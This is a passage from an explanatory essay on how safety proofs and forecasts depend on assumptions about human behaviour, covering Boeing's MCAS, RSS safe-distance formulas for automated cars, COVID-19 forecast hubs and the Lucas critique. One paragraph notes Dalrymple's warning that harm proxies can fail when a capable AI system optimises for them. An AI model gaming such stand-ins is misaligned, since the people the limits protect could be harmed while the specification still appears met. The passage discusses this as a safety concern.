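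FAA oversight was also weak. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that certified aircraft for it. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them. The JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

This reading explains why the larger stabiliser movement received so little scrutiny and why the crews had so little information, but not why a single sensor looked acceptable to engineers who were following the rules. It looked acceptable because of the "major" rating, which depended on assumptions about how pilots would react. *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators told victims' families that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines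 but turned out to be incorrect. A larger FAA office that checked only for compliance would have passed them. The modelling error also extends beyond the 737 MAX, which is why the NTSB wanted the same assumptions re-examined on other aircraft types.

A simplified calculation shows what the assumption concealed. Suppose that each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and that the pilot then takes back r degrees. After n activations, each followed by such a correction, the stabiliser is out of trim by

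n(2.5 − r)

If r is exactly 2.5, this is zero for every n and repeated activations are no worse than one, so Boeing's conclusion follows from its premise. If r is 2, the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of trim after four rounds, and the fifth activation takes it to 4.5 degrees, past its limit of 4.2. If the pilot reverses only a tenth of each movement, as the Lion Air first officer did with the command described above, the second activation takes the stabiliser past its limit. A proof for r = 2.5 therefore does not apply to a pilot who reverses slightly less.

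An engineer who had to prove the aircraft safe for every r from 0 to 2.5 would have failed, as with the car that must stop on any road. The formula shows why: n has no limit. Engineers who model other drivers for automated cars use such ranges. The redesigned MCAS passes the test for every r because it activates only once, and a pilot can hold the nose up against that activation by pulling the column, without touching the trim switches. The design still depends on the pilot pulling when the column gets heavy, which the crews on both Lion Air flights did within three seconds.

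## Other road users, bounded by what bodies and vehicles can do

Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on pilots taking one particular action within four seconds. An automated car meets thousands of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and its designers know much less about them than Boeing knew about trained crews. Engineers who want safety proofs for such cars therefore mostly assume limits on what people can do, instead of predicting what each person will do, and prove that the car is safe for everything within those limits.

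Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same method for AI systems in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A *nondeterministic* model avoids the problem by assigning each person a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set. Where a probabilistic model might give a driver a one-in-a-thousand chance of braking hard on a given trip, a nondeterministic model might include only an upper limit on her braking, such as 8 m/s². That limit is easy to understand, and it holds whether she brakes for a dog or by mistake.

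### A safe distance behind a human driver

The best-known model of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began by arguing against relying on test mileage. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expected society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software that plans the driving. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a simulator that correctly predicts one driving program's accident rate may be wrong about its successor's if the new program confuses human drivers by doing something odd and nobody has modelled their confusion.

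Their simplest case is a car following another along a single lane. Let v be the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, may accelerate at up to A during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The smallest safe distance between them is

d = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero, if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance needed by the car at the stop sign, with ρ in place of the time between sensor readings. The last term is new. The car in front also needs some distance to stop, and the car behind can use that stretch of road too.

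Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, A = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

- During the response time the car behind covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s.
- Braking from 23 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 66.1 metres.
- The car in front stops within 25 metres.

The safe distance is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres, or about three seconds of driving. Only one of the assumed limits, B = 8, concerns the other driver. If B were 10, the distance would be 67.6 metres, and if the car in front could stop instantly, it would be 87.6. If the designers' own car, the one behind, could be counted on to brake at 8 instead of 4, the distance would be 29.6 metres, so most of the 62.6 metres comes from caution about that car.

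The proof works by induction over time. A situation is *dangerous* when the distance is below the safe one, and a collision can happen only after a dangerous situation has begun. The car behind must then make the *proper response*, which means accelerating at no more than A until ρ has passed, then braking at b or more until the distance is safe again. The formula guarantees that it stays clear of the car in front during this response, so the same argument applies again from the next safe moment. With several cars nearby, the program calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the single-lane case in KeYmaera X, and researchers are still building on the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for example, applies it to driving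 software that runs partly outside the car.

RSS specifies that the car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this over the stronger guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. They based the specification on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They also prove that if everybody made the proper response, there would be no collisions.

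A car can satisfy the weaker specification and still hit a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light too late for the car to stop.

### What physics limits and what custom limits

The number 8 is not a physical limit, since a car with good tyres can brake harder on a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the driver in front brakes harder than that. They want regulators to choose such numbers, because the choice determines what every driver may assume about the others.

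IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must include for each scenario and type of road user, according to a presentation by its working group (IEEE, 2022). The model needs a maximum deceleration for a vehicle in front, and a maximum speed, rate of turning and response time for a pedestrian crossing the road. The assumptions should cover *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, defined as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. At the time, the working group knew of only two such numbers in regulation. One was the German rule that a vehicle in front can be assumed to brake at no more than 10 m/s². The other came from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

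Developers still have to find most of the values themselves. IEEE's working group has since produced an amendment to the standard and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, to choosing and validating the values. The group notes that the standard does not guarantee safety in all scenarios and does not cover errors in perception, such as a camera that misses a cyclist.

The assumptions rest on quite different things:

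| Assumption about another road user | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Brakes at no more than 10 m/s² | Grip of ordinary tyres |
| Brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Drivers' habits, since many cars can brake harder |
| Runs at no more than 12.4 m/s | The human body |
| Does not reverse on a motorway | Law and custom |
| Stays in lane | Law, custom and attention |
| Responds within a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Attention and skill |

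The physical limits in this table all have the form "at most". Physics limits how hard a driver can brake and how fast a pedestrian can run, but it doesn't guarantee that a driver will brake, since the driver may be asleep. The last row is an "at least" assumption, as was Boeing's assumption that pilots would trim away every nose-down command. A proof that a car will not hit the vehicle in front can therefore rest largely on physics, while any proof that the vehicle behind will not hit the car depends on the attention of the driver behind.

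People may also change their behaviour because of the automated cars. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always stop may step out more often. Limits based on how people usually behave could then fail, even though they fitted every earlier recording. The 12.4 m/s limit on running speed stays the same when the approaching car has no driver, so it is invariant under intervention, as the law of the falling weight was.

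### Sets of possible positions

Matthias Althoff's group, which developed the conformance methods for the car brake, also applies reachable sets to other road users. In *set-based prediction*, a program calculates every position that another vehicle could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds, and the automated car may follow only a path that avoids all of them. Althoff and Magdici write in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that they use sets because an engineer can use probabilities to calculate how likely a collision is, but not to prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free under given assumptions.

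If a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², the set of positions it can reach after one second runs from 16 to 21.5 metres ahead. After two seconds it runs from 24 to 46 metres. The length of the set grows with the square of the time, so the set soon becomes very large if the vehicle may also change lanes, turn and drive on the wrong side of the road. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) shrinks the sets by combining motion limits with formalised traffic rules, and also includes road users who may be hidden from the sensors.

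When the group's prediction tool, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, detects that someone has broken a traffic rule, it drops the corresponding assumption for that person only. The set of places that person could reach then grows, which leaves the automated car less room to drive. Like any runtime monitor, the tool reacts only once a violation has begun, so the car still needs a fallback. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes a method that checks each planned path and provides fallback manoeuvres. The method guarantees that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules, which its developers call *legal safety*.

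Another way to shrink the sets is to learn from the other driver's recent behaviour. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) tests this in simulation. Of 1,500 predicted sets, 89 per cent contained the vehicle's planned position. All the sets for the next two time steps were correct, but only 77 per cent of those ten steps ahead were. The errors came mainly when the vehicle changed manoeuvre. The researchers don't consider this critical, because the program recalculates the sets before the later ones are needed. This works if the car can still avoid the vehicle after the correction. But the sets are needed mainly for a driver who swerves after keeping a steady course, and that is when they are least reliable.

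### Too tight and too loose

A limit on pedestrian speed can be set so high that the car can hardly move. IEEE's presentation lists a wide range of measured speeds. Walkers in a laboratory reached at most 1.8 m/s, the maximum in one study of jaywalkers was 4.6 m/s, and the highest figure for running is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A car that needs three seconds to stop has to allow for pedestrians within 5.4 metres of its path if the limit is 1.8 m/s, and within 37 metres if it is 12.4 m/s. On a city street, 37 metres would include almost everyone in sight.

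Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use much smaller numbers. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, they assume half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², then braking at the same rate. She reaches 1 m/s after 25 centimetres and stops after another 25, so cars have to keep half a metre away. But this assumes she brakes after half a second. If she keeps accelerating for two seconds, she travels four metres.

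People the sensors cannot see make the problem worse. At a junction beside a tall building, a hidden car could always be coming fast enough to make pulling out unsafe, so a car designed to allow for every possible speed would never enter the main road. RSS therefore lets designers assume that hidden vehicles keep below a reasonable speed and that hidden pedestrians don't suddenly step out. *Don't double it* (2026) describes earlier systems that assumed the worst, such as an infinitely long vehicle emerging at maximum speed. These systems drove too cautiously, could become stuck in dense traffic, and could create danger by surprising other drivers.

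Recorded traffic shows that drivers sometimes break limits that are set too tight. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated German motorway rules into formal logic in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* and checked them against recordings of merging traffic. When the safe distance assumed a reaction time of one second, drivers were closer than that to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time in the German recording and 4 per cent in the Chinese one. In both, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

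*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), a larger analysis, used 14 million data points from recordings by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. It reports that slightly more than half the drivers kept the safe-distance rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only a little. Some of the apparent violations come from errors in the data, such as vehicles recorded as overlapping.

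Tailgating does not undermine the proof for the automated car, because that proof depends on how hard the driver in front brakes, not on how closely others follow. Lane changes are more serious, because a driver who cuts in too closely puts the automated car at an unsafe distance, and the formula no longer guarantees that it can stop in time.

RSS also lets designers assume that the driver in front has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead of him. The recordings show that this is often false, at least in merging traffic. If the driver in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, a following car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and motorway drivers often follow more closely than that.

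Dalrymple and colleagues account for such failures as follows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model is wrong about one cut-in in four, ten cut-ins reduce the guarantee to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. Far fewer than 94 per cent of such journeys end in a crash, because drivers who cut in seldom brake hard as well. But the proof doesn't include this, and including it would require data about how people drive.

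Such data now exist for driverless fleets. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers on similar roads. The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and many fewer with pedestrians. This is good evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company itself. It is weak evidence about deaths, because at the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents over that distance. The data also measure the whole system, so they can't show which assumptions about other people held.

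In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. In cases like this, RSS would let designers assume that nobody steps out. Near a school at drop-off time, they could drop that assumption and have the car pass parked vehicles more slowly, as a careful human driver would. Somebody has to decide where such exceptions apply, because that can't be derived from mechanics.

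### Eighty decibels

All these limits concern behaviour, but a limit can also serve as a proxy for harm. Kolly and Segerie repeat an example from David Dalrymple in their account of his earlier plan for safe AI. A listener who knows little about music can be confident that her hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, without anyone having to model the composer, the performers or her taste. This illustrates Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, the idea that people can find a set of requirements that keeps an AI system from doing harm without describing everything they value.

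The example works because a cheap instrument can measure the sound level that damages the ear, and because the damage doesn't depend on why the sound was made. The same is true of scalding water, electric shock, radiation and carbon monoxide. It is also true of collisions, which is why a car's specification can be about distances and speeds. Researchers had to study bodies to find the threshold for each kind of harm. Most thresholds depend on how long the exposure lasts, but once known, they apply to any source.

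A physical limit protects people only if every way the system could cause the harm involves the measured quantity. That is nearly true of a loudspeaker and a listener's hearing. It is less true of a household robot, which could deafen someone in a silent room by handing out the wrong pills, since some medicines damage hearing. A car that stops in front of an ambulance can likewise harm the patient without touching anyone.

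Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins can fail when a capable system optimises for them, even if they previously matched people's judgement of harm well. The danger is greatest for a system that can act in many ways, so a limit that is adequate for software controlling a loudspeaker must be supplemented with others if the software also controls the medicine cabinet. Harms done through words have no limit of this kind, because sound level does not distinguish good advice from bad.

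## COVID-19 forecasts and changing behaviour

A safety proof for a car covers a few seconds, which is too short for other drivers to change their habits. An epidemic lasts for months, and people follow the figures throughout. They stay at home when the figures look bad and go out again when they improve, which changes the next figures. The equations for an epidemic are almost as simple as those for a braking car, and it is clear exactly where people's reactions enter them.

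### The equations of an epidemic

The basic model, by Kermack and McKendrick, divides the population into three groups. Let s be the share that is susceptible, i the share that is infectious, and r the share that is removed, meaning recovered or dead.

s' = −βsi

i' = βsi − γi

r' = γi

Here γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. If they are infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 per day. β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible.

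The right-hand sides add up to zero, so s + i + r always equals 1. This is a conservation law for people, like the one for water in a tank, and it holds however people behave. But it doesn't determine how quickly people move from one group to the next.

Doctors can estimate γ by following patients. β is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance of infection at each contact. The chance of infection depends partly on the virus, but no physical law fixes the number of contacts, which falls when people are afraid or when a government orders them to stay at home. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* gives older examples of changes in behaviour, including school closures in 1918 and the spread of condom use during the HIV epidemic.

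The ratio R₀ = β/γ is the number of people whom one infectious person infects at the start. Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million are infectious, that γ is 0.2 and that β is either 0.48 or half of that:

| | Usual contacts | Half the contacts |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Day of the peak | 34 | 161 |
| Infectious at the peak | 219,000 | 14,800 |
| Infected by the end | 88% | 31% |

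Halving contacts delays the peak by four months and makes it about fifteen times smaller. Small errors also matter near R₀ = 1. If people in the right-hand column had 10 per cent more contacts, about 32,000 of them would be infectious at the peak instead of 14,800.

One can still prove something without knowing how people will behave. Let β₀ be the usual value of β, with R₀ = β₀/γ, and consider the quantity

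F = i + s − (ln s)/R₀

The rate of change of F is γi(β/β₀ − 1). With usual contacts this is zero and F stays constant, like the energy of the ideal bouncing ball. When people reduce their contacts, F falls, like a real ball's energy. Since F starts at about 1, i can never exceed 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, which is 0.219 for R₀ = 2.4. So if nobody has more contacts than usual, at most 219,000 people in the city will be infectious at once, however their contacts vary below that level.

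This guarantee is the same kind as the one for drivers who brake at no more than 8 m/s². It has the same weakness, because a limit of 219,000 is of little use to a hospital that might see 14,800. β₀ is also less fixed than a sprinter's top speed, since a new variant can raise it.

### Forecasts of deaths

Hospitals need to know what will happen as well as what cannot happen, so forecasters have to assume how much contact people will have. Suppose R₀ is 1.2 and forecasters expect cases to keep growing at 4 per cent a day. If people reduce their contacts by a quarter on the day of the forecast, cases will fall by 2 per cent a day instead. The forecast will then be too high by a factor of 1.5 after one week and 5.4 after four.

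From April 2020, universities, companies and government agencies sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models and 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Each prediction included ranges, including one that should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time.

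The Hub also combined the forecasts, usually by taking the median. The combined forecast's 95 per cent range contained the actual number 90 per cent of the time, compared with 31 to 93 per cent for single models. Cramer and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing the actual number, so a lower score is better. For example, if a 50 per cent range runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the width is 20 and the penalty is 40, so the score for that range is 60. The combined forecast had 39 per cent less error by this score than a baseline that repeats last week's number. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. A separate comparison, *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, found that none of 27 individual models beat a simple mean or median of the forecasts on the same kind of score,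 averaged over all locations.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. For most models, the share of outcomes inside the 95 per cent ranges hardly changed between one and four weeks, so the ranges had mostly widened along with the errors. Ranges don't always widen enough. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that, for influenza hospital admissions in 2021–22, the combined forecast's 95 per cent range contained the actual number 90 per cent of the time at one week and 84 per cent at four.

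The 90 per cent figure for deaths is good, but most of those 79 weeks resembled the week before. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95 per cent range contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time.

Deaths are also relatively easy to forecast, because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected. Reported cases respond sooner when people change how much contact they have. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that 95 per cent ranges for cases contained the reported number less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the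 last set, the reported number fell outside the range for most places, even one week ahead.

### Scenarios that did not come true

To plan months ahead, many modellers assume what people will do and calculate what would follow, instead of trying to forecast behaviour. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, collected such projections for periods of 12 to 52 weeks. In nearly every round, it specified four scenarios by combining two values of one uncertain quantity, such as vaccine uptake, with two values of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

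A model's projection is hard to score if the scenario's assumptions turn out wrong. Suppose a scenario assumes a state will keep its mask rule, and a model projects 300 deaths a week. The state drops the rule, and 500 people die each week. The difference may come from the dropped rule, a faulty model, or both. Even an accurate projection wouldn't show that the model was sound, because the errors from a wrong assumption and a faulty model can cancel out.

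Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored only the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions were close to what happened. They could score 31 per cent of the scenario-weeks. Unforeseen variants made the assumptions wrong in 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks after a round began. In three early rounds, one of the two assumptions concerned rules on behaviour, such as distancing, but Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check whether those assumptions had come true.

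In the remaining weeks, the combined projection's 95 per cent range contained the actual figure about 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for a typical single model. It correctly projected whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It correctly projected only 24 per cent of the increases, which hospitals most need to know about. These results are biased in the projections' favour because the evaluators chose the closest scenarios after the event.

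Howerton and colleagues expected the scenarios closest to reality to give the most accurate projections, and they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

They suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions, as the Bonneville engineers did after the 1996 blackout. That would separate the two kinds of error, but someone would first have to find out how much contact people had actually had. The grid's instruments recorded voltages and power flows during the blackout, but no instrument records contacts between people so directly.

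### Report 9

The best-known epidemic projection appeared in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9 of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team. The report, published on 16 March 2020, gave estimates for Great Britain and the United States using a model that simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces. The team used a central R₀ of 2.4, estimated from Wuhan data, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6, according to *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM).

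The model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. It projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain even if the sick were isolated and the old were shielded. The report therefore recommended suppression, meaning measures strong enough to bring infections down. On the day it appeared, the British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it announced a lockdown. By the summer, about 40,000 people in the United Kingdom had died of COVID-19.

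Some critics compared the 40,000 with the 510,000 and concluded that the model had failed. Defenders replied that the larger number described a country that did nothing, which Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely. The defenders are right about what the number meant, but this also means that it can't be confirmed, for the same reason that most of the Scenario Hub's weeks can't be scored. It is best read as something like an upper limit, as the 219,000 was for the city of a million. In the simple equations, no population can do worse than one that doesn't react, provided that R₀ is right.

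Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, ran the Imperial model again and found that it would have forecast the later deaths well with an R₀ of about 3.5. In the simple equations, that raises the limit on the share of people infectious at once from 22 to 36 per cent. The result supports the model's structure, though less than it seems to, because they chose the R₀ after seeing the deaths. Edeling and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters largely determined its output, and that the model could amplify errors in those 19 by up to 300 per cent.

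A more serious criticism is that estimates of the lives saved by a lockdown should compare it with what frightened people would have done without it, not with a population that doesn't react. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and estimated that fatal infections were already declining before the full lockdown. This suggests that milder measures and people's own caution had already caused much of the fall in transmission. It doesn't show how much each contributed, since the government's advice, the news from Italy and Report 9 all reached the public within a few days of each other.

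It is also unclear how much of the government's response was due to the report. Its advisers had considered an earlier Imperial College paper, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), on 3 March, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their modelling had informed policy in the preceding weeks. To measure the effect of publication, one would need to know what the government would have done without it.

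If a forecast changes behaviour, accuracy can be a poor measure of its value. Suppose that 1,000 people will die if nobody is warned, and that every two deaths in the forecast make people careful enough to prevent one. A forecast of 1,000 deaths then leads to 500 and looks badly wrong. A forecast of 667 leads to about 667 and looks perfect, but 167 more people die. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that comes true even after everyone has reacted to it. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, which is the quantity that was missing to begin with.

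### Models in which people react

Modellers can write the reaction into the equations. A simple way is to let contacts fall as infections rise:

β = β₀/(1 + i/K)

K is the share of infectious people at which the population halves its contacts. The epidemic can grow only while β is greater than γ, so i must be below K(R₀ − 1). If people halve their contacts when 5,000 in a million are infectious, and R₀ is 2.4, the number of infectious people per million cannot rise above 7,000, whereas without the reaction it peaked at 219,000. Infections then decline slowly, and if people grow tired of being careful and K doubles, the limit doubles too.

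A model without this feedback can fit early data well and still be wrong about the total number of infections. If people have already halved their contacts when a modeller estimates β, she might get an R₀ of 1.2 and expect 31 per cent of the population to catch the disease. If everyone then returns to normal, the share could approach 88 per cent. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* argues that standard models misjudge both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it will eventually infect.

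It is less clear whether modelling the feedback improves forecasts. In the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, three of 26 models assumed that distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. One of the three beat the baseline both nationally and for the states. In the evaluation of death forecasts by Cramer and colleagues, the same three teams' models had errors of 92, 99 and 137 per cent of the baseline's. These results show no sign of a large advantage from modelling changes in behaviour, but they are weak evidence because they cover only three teams, whose models differed in many other ways.

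*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three ways of including behaviour in the same kind of model, using the first COVID-19 wave in nine places. One took people's movements from mobility data, and the other two calculated people's reactions from the state of the epidemic. None was consistently best, but one of these two, which moved people between more and less cautious groups, often forecast as well as the model with mobility data, or better. This is encouraging for predicting reactions instead of measuring them, although a first wave is the simplest case because people had not yet tired of precautions.

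Many models described as behavioural don't predict how people will react. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* describes a model that uses movement between neighbourhoods and crowding indoors, and its forecasts for the next week generally agreed with the reported cases. But it keeps movement and contact patterns fixed during the forecast period, so it relies on people doing much the same next week as they did last week. A review of 105 Belgian models, *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, found that statistical models likewise treated behaviour as an outside input.

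Forecasters in Australia often predicted much larger peaks than occurred, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. People becoming more careful as cases rose could explain this error, but so could underestimating the population's immunity. In mid-2021, the Scenario Hub's projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though its scenarios allowed for roughly the right transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection had faded faster than expected and that people had relaxed after a quiet early summer. The projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, when modellers had early data from South Africa and people's behaviour was relatively stable.

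## Inflation, unemployment and parameters that move with policy

Epidemic modellers had to guess how people would react to a new disease. Central banks start from an easier position because they have decades of data on prices, wages and output, and large staffs to study it. Economics also has equations that always hold, as conservation laws do in mechanics.

### Sums that always add up

Every purchase is also a sale, so a country's output must equal what households, firms, governments and foreigners spend on it:

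Y = C + I + G + X − M

Here Y is output, C is household consumption, I is investment (including goods that firms add to their stocks), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The equation is an *accounting identity*. It follows from how statisticians define the terms, so it holds however people behave. Forecasters can also use it to catch mistakes, because output can't grow if C, I, G and X all fall and M rises.

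The identity doesn't determine what people will do. Suppose output is 100 and the government cuts its purchases by 5. If nobody else's spending changes, output falls to 95. If households fear for their jobs and spend 3 less, it falls to 92. If firms expect lower taxes and invest 5 more, it stays at 100. All three outcomes satisfy the identity. An engineer with a water tank has the same kind of equation, but she can also measure the flow through a valve at each setting, while economists have to estimate from past data how much of an extra pound households spend. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) reports that most central banks use models that combine such behavioural equations with the identities.

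### The trade-off that disappears when a government uses it

In the 1960s, one behavioural equation seemed to offer governments a choice. Unemployment had usually been lower, and output higher, in years of higher inflation. Large forecasting models included this pattern, and simulations with them implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that such simulations were worthless, however well the models fitted the data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, makes the argument with several models, and one of them reduces to a single line:

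y = α(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Only unexpected inflation affects output. In Lucas's explanation, a producer sees the price of her own product but not prices in general. When her price rises, she can't tell whether people want more of her product or all prices are rising, so she produces somewhat more. If she had expected all prices to rise by that much, she would not have produced more.

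Let α be 0.5, and suppose that inflation has varied around an average of 2 per cent for thirty years, so that people expect 2 per cent. Output then follows

y = 0.5(π − 2) = 0.5π − 1

An economist who plots output against inflation finds this line. If policy stays the same, the next ten years of data also fall on it, so her equation passes a test on fresh data. The government then asks what would happen if it raised average inflation to 6 per cent. Her equation gives 0.5 × 6 − 1, a gain of 2 per cent in output every year. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, output is 0.5 × (6 − 6), which is zero, and the new data fall on the line y = 0.5π − 3.

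Output may rise by 2 per cent in the first year, before people notice the change, so early evidence would support the wrong equation. Lucas reported something similar about the inflation of his time. The models had roughly forecast its first phase but not the later worsening of the trade-off.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, α depends on how often a rise in one price reflects a general rise:

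α = β × τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here β measures how willing producers are to shift work from one period to another, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. With β = 1 and equal variances, α is 0.5. If erratic policy then triples σ², α falls to 0.25, because producers learn that a higher price usually means everything costs more.

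Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. A firm that expects the credit to last has no reason to hurry, but a firm that expects it to end next year buys now. Using plausible interest and depreciation rates, he calculated that a credit which governments offer often but always withdraw could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one, he estimated 4.5 times the effect. Unlike the speed of the falling steel weight, the effect of a tax credit depends on what firms expect of future credits.

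Lucas argued that econometric models consist of people's decision rules, and that people change those rules when policy changes, so a change of policy changes the model. He praised the models' short-term forecasts, and explained that forecasters kept them accurate by shifting an equation's constant after a run of errors. But this accuracy provides no evidence about policies that nobody has tried. Economists could predict the effects of policy, he argued, if governments followed stable rules that people understood, and institutions that fix their rules in advance come closer to meeting this condition.

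Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique explained in practice. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, as the critique would suggest, but oil prices also jumped. Keynesian economists who tested for changes in behaviour doubted that such changes were the main cause of the rise.

### Models built on preferences and technology

If decision rules change with policy, a model must be built on something that doesn't. Economists proposed preferences, such as how much people value consumption today over consumption next year, and technology, such as how much a factory produces with given machines and workers. *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models start from these "deep" parameters and calculate what households and firms would choose under each policy. In the example, such a model would contain α and a rule that people expect average inflation. When the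 government raises the average to 6 per cent, πᵉ rises with it, and the model correctly predicts no gain.

This works only if the deep parameters stay fixed. The best-known model of this type, by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, has 36 parameters that economists estimate from seven data series. Seventeen of the parameters describe random shocks, and some of the others describe neither preferences nor technology. For example, in the model only a fixed share of firms can reset their prices each quarter, which makes prices adjust slowly. But a café that reprints its menu once a year when inflation is 2 per cent will reprint it more often at 20 per cent, so that share probably depends on policy.

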